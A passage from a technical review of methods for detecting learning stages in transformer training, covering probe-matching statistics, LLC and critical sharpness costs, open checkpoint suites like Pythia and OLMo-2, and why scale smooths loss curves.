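Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Algebra*, trained small transformers on sequences of 200 algebraic facts. Each fact has the form $xy = z$, but the letters stand for different elements in every sequence, so the network must infer what each letter means from the other facts. The training loss passed through five stages, marked by drops or plateaus, in the same order across seeds and model settings. The researchers also tracked seven skill metrics.

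| Stage | Skills that improved |
|---|---|
| 1 | Predicting the "=" sign and the comma |
| 2 | Predicting symbols from the right algebraic group, and favouring the two symbols in the question as answers |
| 3 | Copying the answer from an identical fact, then from one with the order reversed |
| 4 | Recognising identity elements and ruling out impossible answers |
| 5 | Combining facts by associativity |

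The match is good partly because the early skills affect so much of the text. Each fact takes five tokens, counting the comma, and two of them are punctuation, so punctuation makes up 40 per cent of the sequence. Copying an identical fact could answer about 68 per cent of the questions, averaged over sequence lengths. Of all the questions, identity recognition could answer about 4 per cent that the copying methods could not, and ruling out answers could add about 3 per cent. Both of these skills improved gradually, so a detector that looks for jumps would find little in either the loss or the metrics. Natural text involves many skills that affect far fewer tokens than any of these.

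### How much a match is worth

The argument for validating a detector with probes is that the detector has no information about the skill, so it should return the step at which a probe jumps only if something real happened there. This is why the matches Hoogland and colleagues found between LLC stages and skills are persuasive. The objection is that language models learn so many things that a researcher with enough probes will find some change near any boundary.

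A calculation with invented numbers shows how strong the objection is. A run lasts $T = 100{,}000$ steps, and a detector returns four well-separated boundaries that are all noise. A researcher has $n$ independent probes, each of which changes once at a random step, and accepts any probe change within $\delta$ steps of a boundary as the explanation for that boundary. The chance that a given boundary gets an explanation is $1 - (1 - 2\delta/T)^n$, by the same formula as for randomly placed boundaries.

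If a real boundary always has a match, then finding a match multiplies the odds that the boundary is real by 1 divided by this chance.

| Probes | Tolerance (steps) | Chance that one boundary has a match | Chance that all four do | Factor on the odds from one match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 2% | 0% | 50 |
| 5 | 5,000 | 41% | 1% | 2.4 |
| 20 | 1,000 | 33% | 1% | 3.0 |
| 20 | 5,000 | 88% | 58% | 1.1 |
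| 67 | 1,000 | 74% | 30% | 1.3 |

With 20 probes and a loose tolerance, a researcher could match all four meaningless boundaries to probe changes more often than not. A match with a single probe named in advance, at a tight tolerance, is much stronger evidence that a boundary is meaningful.

The steps at which real probes change are clustered. Suppose 12 of the 20 probes change at random steps within the first 5,000. A boundary at step 2,000 with a tolerance of 1,000 steps then matches at least one of them 99.8 per cent of the time. Pythia's early training has a similar cluster. Previous-token heads formed between steps 512 and 1,000 in the 160M and 410M models. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) reports that the induction score of the 14M model jumped between steps 1,200 and 2,000. The 410M and 1B models had learned agreement by step 2,000, when the 160M model reached the bottom of its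 below-chance dip. The learning-rate warmup ends at step 1,430, so a detector that marked only the end of warmup would be within 1,000 steps of all these events. Matching them is therefore weak evidence for the hidden Markov model's boundary at step 2,000 in the 160M model.

Dependence between probes, by contrast, makes the formula overstate the risk of coincidence. Barez and colleagues note that several attention heads can specialise during the same short window of training. If 20 probes all depend on induction heads, they provide roughly one chance of a match instead of 20.

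Comparing seeds removes the need to count independent probes. If a boundary and a skill share a cause, the steps at which they occur should vary together across seeds. A detector that returned step 6,500 for each of Howe's 30 small transformers would always be within 900 steps of the transition, but it would not show which seeds learned induction early.

### Using both

The two approaches work best in sequence, with the probes and the tolerance fixed before anyone sees the detector's output. The detector can run on any densely logged training data, and researchers can then use its boundaries to decide where to save extra checkpoints and run compute-intensive probes. Some probes should run at regular intervals wherever the boundaries fall, because the detector may miss events such as the below-chance dip. Those probes should include signed, continuous scores, such as the logit difference,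 and a comparison with an untrained network.

If no probe explains a boundary, one can compare the checkpoints on either side of it, find the examples on which their outputs differ most, and build a new probe from what those examples share. That probe will match the boundary in the original run because it was built from those checkpoints, so it has to be tested on a run with a new seed. Dahiya and Blondin similarly chose their copying heads on one set of prompts and measured the effect on another.

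Even when the timing agrees across seeds, the change at the boundary may not have produced the skill. Researchers can test whether it did by blocking the change during training, as Chen and colleagues did with grammatical attention in BERT, or by transplanting the later weights into an earlier checkpoint. Dahiya and Blondin's transplant closed 35 per cent of the gap in logit difference between the floor and the finished 160M model, so the suppressing head explains an important part of the recovery but not all of it.

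## Detection in large pretraining runs

A detector that works on a small transformer may need too much compute or storage for a model with billions of parameters. Some methods use only the logged loss, while others need thousands of extra gradient computations at every checkpoint.

### What each method needs

The table gives the compute for each measurement in units of gradients, where one gradient is a forward and a backward pass on one batch. A forward pass alone takes about a third as much compute. The storage column is for a model with 7 billion parameters at four bytes each, so one copy of the weights takes 28 GB.

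| What the method needs | Methods | Gradients per measurement | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logged scalars | Changepoint, acceleration and alarm rules on the loss | 0 | Negligible |
| Saved weights | Norms, ranks, heavy-tail exponents, hidden Markov models | 0 | 28 GB per checkpoint |
| Successive updates | Spectrum of the last 20 updates | 0 | 560 GB during training |
| Forward passes | Per-token losses, CKA, output comparison | 1/3 per batch of inputs | 28 GB per checkpoint |
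| Forward passes along an update | Critical sharpness | About 2 | 28 GB per checkpoint |
| Gradients | Commutator defect, nine repeats | 36 | 28 GB per checkpoint |
| Hessian-vector products | Sharpness, POLCA's directions | Hundreds or more | 1.4 TB for 50 directions |
| Sampling | Local learning coefficient (LLC) | 4,000 | 28 GB per checkpoint |

Storage limits even methods that need no gradients. Hoogland and colleagues saved 5,000 checkpoints of their two-layer language model, which take about 67 GB. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the same number would take 140 TB. The Adam optimiser keeps two running averages for every weight, so a checkpoint that lets training resume exactly is about three times as large as the weights alone.

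Estimating the LLC across one run of that small model took about 200 hours on an A100 GPU, compared with 6 hours to train it. For additional seeds, Hoogland and colleagues used fewer chains and needed only about 2 hours on TPUs, Google's AI chips. Cutting 20 chains to one would make estimation 20 times as fast, and training ran four times as fast on the TPUs, so the 2-hour figure implies about one chain per checkpoint, or fewer checkpoints, and probably noisier estimates.

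They found the time grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. A 7-billion-parameter model is about 2,100 times the size of theirs, so 200 GPU hours would become 420,000 and 2 TPU hours would become 4,200. The GPU figure is probably too high, because such a small model cannot keep a GPU fully busy.

Counting tokens gives a more favourable comparison. If the chains used the checkpoints 100 steps apart, the sampling processed about 205 billion tokens. That is 41 times as many as the small model trained on, but 5 per cent of the 4 trillion in the main pretraining stage of OLMo-2 7B. LLC estimation might therefore take a small share of a large run's compute, but only if 200-step chains still settle in a model 70 times larger than any on which Lau and colleagues checked the estimator against exact values.

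### Critical sharpness

Kalra and colleagues, a group from Meta and the University of Maryland, measure curvature at scale without second derivatives. Let $\Delta\theta$ be the direction of the next update, so that a step with learning rate $\eta$ moves the weights to $\theta - \eta\,\Delta\theta$. The critical learning rate is the smallest one at which this step raises the loss, and critical sharpness is its scaled inverse:

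$$\eta_c = \inf\{\eta > 0 : L(\theta - \eta\,\Delta\theta) > L(\theta)\}, \qquad \lambda_c = \frac{2}{\eta_c}.$$

A two-phase line search finds $\eta_c$. The exponential phase starts from a guess and doubles the learning rate until the loss exceeds its current value, or halves it until the loss falls below that value. This leaves an interval whose upper end is twice its lower end. The binary phase tests the midpoint, keeps the half that contains the crossing and repeats until the two ends differ by at most one part in 16. The midpoint of the final interval is the estimate of $\eta_c$. Each search starts from the previous estimate, so it usually needs five or six forward passes. The first may need more, and Kalra and colleagues cap the exponential phase at 40 steps.

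If the gradient of the earlier quadratic loss, with curvatures 20 and 1, has a component of 1 along each eigenvector, the loss rises once $\eta$ exceeds $4/21 \approx 0.190$, so the critical sharpness is 10.5. A search that starts at 0.1 finds a lower loss there and a higher loss at 0.2. It then tests 0.15, 0.175 and 0.1875, all of which lower the loss, and returns 0.194. These five forward passes give an estimate of 10.3 for the critical sharpness.

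This differs from the Hessian sharpness of 20 because the update is not aligned with the sharpest direction. Expanding the loss to second order along the update gives the directional sharpness, which for plain gradient descent is a weighted average of the Hessian's eigenvalues:

$$\lambda_c \approx \lambda_{\text{dir}} = \frac{\Delta\theta^{\top} H \Delta\theta}{\Delta\theta^{\top} g} = \frac{\sum_i c_i^2 \lambda_i}{\sum_i c_i^2} \le \lambda_{\max}.$$

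Here $c_i$ is the component of the gradient $g$ along eigenvector $i$. If the component along the flat direction were 3 instead of 1, critical sharpness would fall to 2.9 while the largest eigenvalue stayed at 20. A jump in critical sharpness can therefore mean that the gradient has turned towards a steep direction while the loss landscape has stayed the same. For Adam, the same relation holds approximately, with the preconditioned Hessian in place of $H$.

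Kalra and colleagues checked the measure on their GPT-style transformers with about 100 million parameters. Critical sharpness followed the preconditioned sharpness throughout, but it oscillated below the stability limit.

In the public checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B, critical sharpness fell early in training, then began a long rise that continued through mid-training, the short final phase on a new data mix. The decaying learning rate could explain the rise. Kalra and colleagues did not apply a boundary rule. The plateau rule would probably give one boundary, at the minimum between the fall and the rise.

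The OLMo-2 measurements are approximate, partly because they used batches about 60 times smaller than the original run's roughly 4 million tokens, which changes the stability limit. Kalra and colleagues also had no access to the optimiser's state, so they rebuilt it at each checkpoint by accumulating Adam's averages over 100 batches without updating the weights. They then averaged the critical learning rate over the next 100 batches. This takes about as much compute per checkpoint as six of the original training steps. Someone with access to the live run could skip the rebuilding and measure on full batches every 100 steps, which would add about 2 per cent to the compute.

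In *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) also found an early fall in sharpness. They trained models with 93 and 170 million parameters and computed the largest eigenvalues of the raw Hessian, which were high after the first update and then dropped sharply. They describe this as contrary to progressive sharpening, but Kalra and colleagues saw a similar early fall before a long rise, so the two results differ mainly in what happens later. The two studies also measured different quantities and used different learning rate schedules, with Zhou and colleagues keeping the rate constant after warmup.

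A model's abilities can change greatly with no obvious change in the sharpness curve. During mid-training, OLMo-2 7B's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, jumped from 25 to 58 per cent by the checkpoint at 5 billion tokens, while critical sharpness continued to rise. The mid-training mix was about 21 per cent mathematics, so the new data probably caused the jump.

Kalra and colleagues also define a relative critical sharpness for changes of data, based on the smallest learning rate at which an update computed on one dataset raises the loss on another. With updates from mostly mathematical text, this value was about ten times higher for the original web text than for the other tasks, so even small steps would damage performance on web text. The curves for the different tasks crossed when about 70 per cent of the mix was web text. In separate training runs of a billion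 tokens each, the best balance between mathematics and general knowledge came at about 60 per cent. Measuring relative critical sharpness at a planned change of data could show whether the new phase is likely to undo earlier learning, which cannot be determined from a boundary in the loss.

### Open checkpoint suites

Outside the companies that train large models, this research depends on a few public sets of checkpoints. Each Pythia model has 154 checkpoints, including the starting weights, and most are about 2 billion tokens apart. All the checkpoints for the 6.9-billion-parameter model take up about 4 TB. The PolyPythias runs add seeds, but only for the smaller sizes.

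*Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) examines 26 checkpoints from each size of OLMo-2 (1, 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters), a model family with open training data. The checkpoints are taken every 1,000 steps up to 10,000 and at logarithmic intervals afterwards. The study tracks how the models compare entities, such as countries by area. Because the smaller models did not learn the task reliably, the researchers extended the analysis to nine comparison tasks only for the 32-billion-parameter model. The study looks for phases in learning one named skill, so it is a probe study, though it uses a larger model than any of the skill-agnostic work.

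Of these suites, OPEN-1B has the most closely spaced checkpoints. Testing a detector on it could show how much performance drops when the spacing widens from 100 steps to 1,000.

### Boundaries reported on the suites

*Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) searches for stage boundaries in large-scale pretraining without choosing particular skills to track. It studies the readout, the matrix that turns a model's last hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The paper describes the readouts of 32 checkpoints with one shared dictionary of directions, called features. Each token's row in the matrix is a sum of a few features, and each feature can grow, shrink or rotate during training. The method needs only the checkpoints' weights.

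One study computed six measures of change between neighbouring checkpoints, such as how far the features rotate, and combined them into a score that is high only where several measures change at once. For a null comparison, it shifted each measure in time by a separate amount. In Pythia models with 160 million, 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, the score peaked between steps 512 and 1,600, with p-values of 0.005, 0.005 and 0.04 respectively. In OLMo-2 7B, it peaked between steps 9,000 and 28,000, but 12 per cent of the time-shifted comparisons had a peak at least as large.

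This null tests whether the six measures peak together, but anything that affects all six at once, such as the training schedule, would pass the test. Pythia's learning-rate warmup ends at step 1,430, inside the window. In both windows, the last step is about 3.1 times the first, which suggests that their width comes from the method, not from how long the change lasted.

To test the schedule, He and colleagues trained four models with 31 million parameters. When they multiplied only the readout's learning rate by 0.25, 1 and 4, the median step at which features peaked was 128, 64 and 32, respectively. This is expected if the timing depends on the sum of the readout's learning rates over the steps so far. During a linear warmup, that sum grows with the square of the step, so a fourfold higher rate should halve the time.

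Halving the warmup length left the median peak unchanged, but the predicted move from step 64 to about step 45 falls between two checkpoints, so the test was too coarse to show much. The readout's timing depends on a training setting, but the role of the warmup is still unclear. He and colleagues trained each of these models only once, and the final losses differed by at most 0.06.

Their results also make it harder to date skills with probes. At step 512 of Pythia 6.9B's training, a linear classifier could tell from the hidden state whether a sentence's subject was singular or plural with almost perfect accuracy, but the model's own choice of verb was still at chance. A probe that scores outputs could date this skill to when the readout learned to express it. A detector that responds to hidden states could then correctly place its boundary earlier and appear wrong.

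*Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) reports three phases in both Pythia and OLMo-2 while the loss fell almost steadily. The phases appear in RankMe and α-ReQ, two spectrum statistics computed on the last layer. After an initial "warmup" phase, the representation spreads over more directions and later concentrates on fewer. OLMo-2 7B may go through further phases late in training. Steady drift is a less plausible explanation for a rise followed by a fall than for a series of distinct states, but the learning rate also rises and then falls in both families, which could explain the pattern. RankMe also did poorly in Kakati's known-answer test, so its turning points may not date the phase boundaries reliably.

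Stage boundaries found in one model suite need not match those in another. *Crosscoding Through Time* places changes in OLMo-1B near 2 and 4 billion tokens, in addition to the levelling-off at 33 billion. In BLOOM-1B, another open model, performance levelled off at about 55 billion tokens, but the activations kept changing until 341 billion.

### Why size hides boundaries

A larger model trained on more data learns more skills, and the transitions in which it learns them overlap. Suppose each skill takes 1 per cent of the run to learn and starts at a random time. With 100 skills, the model is learning an average of one at any moment and often none, so the slope of the loss changes visibly. With 10,000 skills, it is learning about 100 at once. That number varies by only about 10 per cent, so the average loss looks smooth.

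Large runs use large batches, which reduce the noise in the average loss. If the losses on single tokens were independent with a standard deviation of 3, the average over 4 million tokens would have a standard deviation of only 0.0015. In the earlier example, a drop of 4 on one token in 10,000 lowers the average by 0.0004. If the drop happens within a few steps, averaging 100 steps on each side would reveal it. If it takes 10,000 steps, it is hard to distinguish from the ordinary decline, which on the earlier example curve, $2 + 8t^{-1/3}$, is 0.0007 over 10,000 steps around step 500,000. Kangaslahti and colleagues split the loss by token and direction to avoid averaging over all tokens, but the directions require repeated Hessian computations.

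Sparse checkpoints make early transitions especially hard to date. If induction heads formed in OLMo-2 7B after as many tokens as in the models studied by Olsson et al., they would form between about steps 600 and 1,200, and a run that saved checkpoints every 1,000 steps would have only one from that period.

Many large runs also change the batch size, which can produce a boundary even if the learning rate stays constant. Zhou and colleagues changed the learning rate, the batch size, or both after 10 billion tokens of training. Cutting the learning rate 16-fold, raising the batch size 16-fold, or doing both by a factor of four gave nearly identical loss curves. Cutting the learning rate fourfold without changing the batch size gave a different curve. The curves depended on the ratio of learning rate to batch size, which sets the amount of noise in the updates. Checking a boundary against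 the schedule therefore requires plotting this ratio as well as the learning rate.

Warmup presents a similar problem at the start of a run. When Zhou and colleagues shortened it to 16 steps, the loss plateaued near the end of warmup in every run, and higher learning rates produced larger spikes. A longer warmup keeps the learning rate low until the sharpness has fallen, so a well-tuned warmup will tend to end near a real change in the loss landscape. The two events will then be hard to separate in a single run.

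### The largest models tested

The table gives the largest language model on which each skill-agnostic method has a published result among the work described so far.

| Method | Largest model (parameters) | Result there |
|---|---|---|
| Critical sharpness | 7 billion | An early fall, then a long rise; no boundary rule |
| Readout dictionary | 7 billion | A window in Pythia 6.9B, none beyond chance in OLMo-2 7B |
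| Rank of representations | At least 7 billion | Three phases |
| Sigmoid fits to token losses | 1.5 billion | Staggered learning times |
| PELT on a probe-based index | 1.4 billion | No changepoint |
| Hidden Markov model | 410 million | Mostly linear maps |
| Update spectrum | 124 million | Correlation with the loss |
| POLCA | 40 million | Clusters with simple grammatical labels |
| LLC with the plateau rule | 3.4 million | Four boundaries, three with matching changes in skill |

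Researchers have therefore tried the methods with the best evidence for meaningful boundaries only on small models. At 7 billion parameters, the evidence consists of several descriptive curves and one boundary test, which succeeded on Pythia but did not reach significance on OLMo-2. None of these studies includes a null run at that size.

No published work appears to have run a skill-agnostic detector on a frontier model, one of the most capable models of its time. Kalra and colleagues worked partly at Meta, but their largest test used the Allen Institute's public checkpoints. Findings on open models may carry over to frontier models. *Logic Before Language* cites work showing that models acquire skills in a broadly similar order across seeds, model families and training mixtures. But that work tested behaviour, and the weights and curvature may not change in the same way even when models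 acquire skills in a similar order.

Outsiders cannot check a claim about stages in a closed run, because they have neither the checkpoints nor the raw log. Even with an open model, they usually have one run per size, no optimiser state and too little compute to train it again with another schedule or seed. The developer can branch a run from a checkpoint with a different learning rate, save extra checkpoints around a suspected boundary and compare two data orders over a short stretch of training.

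The loss, learning rate, batch size and restart status at each of a million steps fit in only about 16 MB at four bytes per value. Releasing these values would let outsiders at least test whether a reported boundary in the loss coincides with a change in the training recipe.
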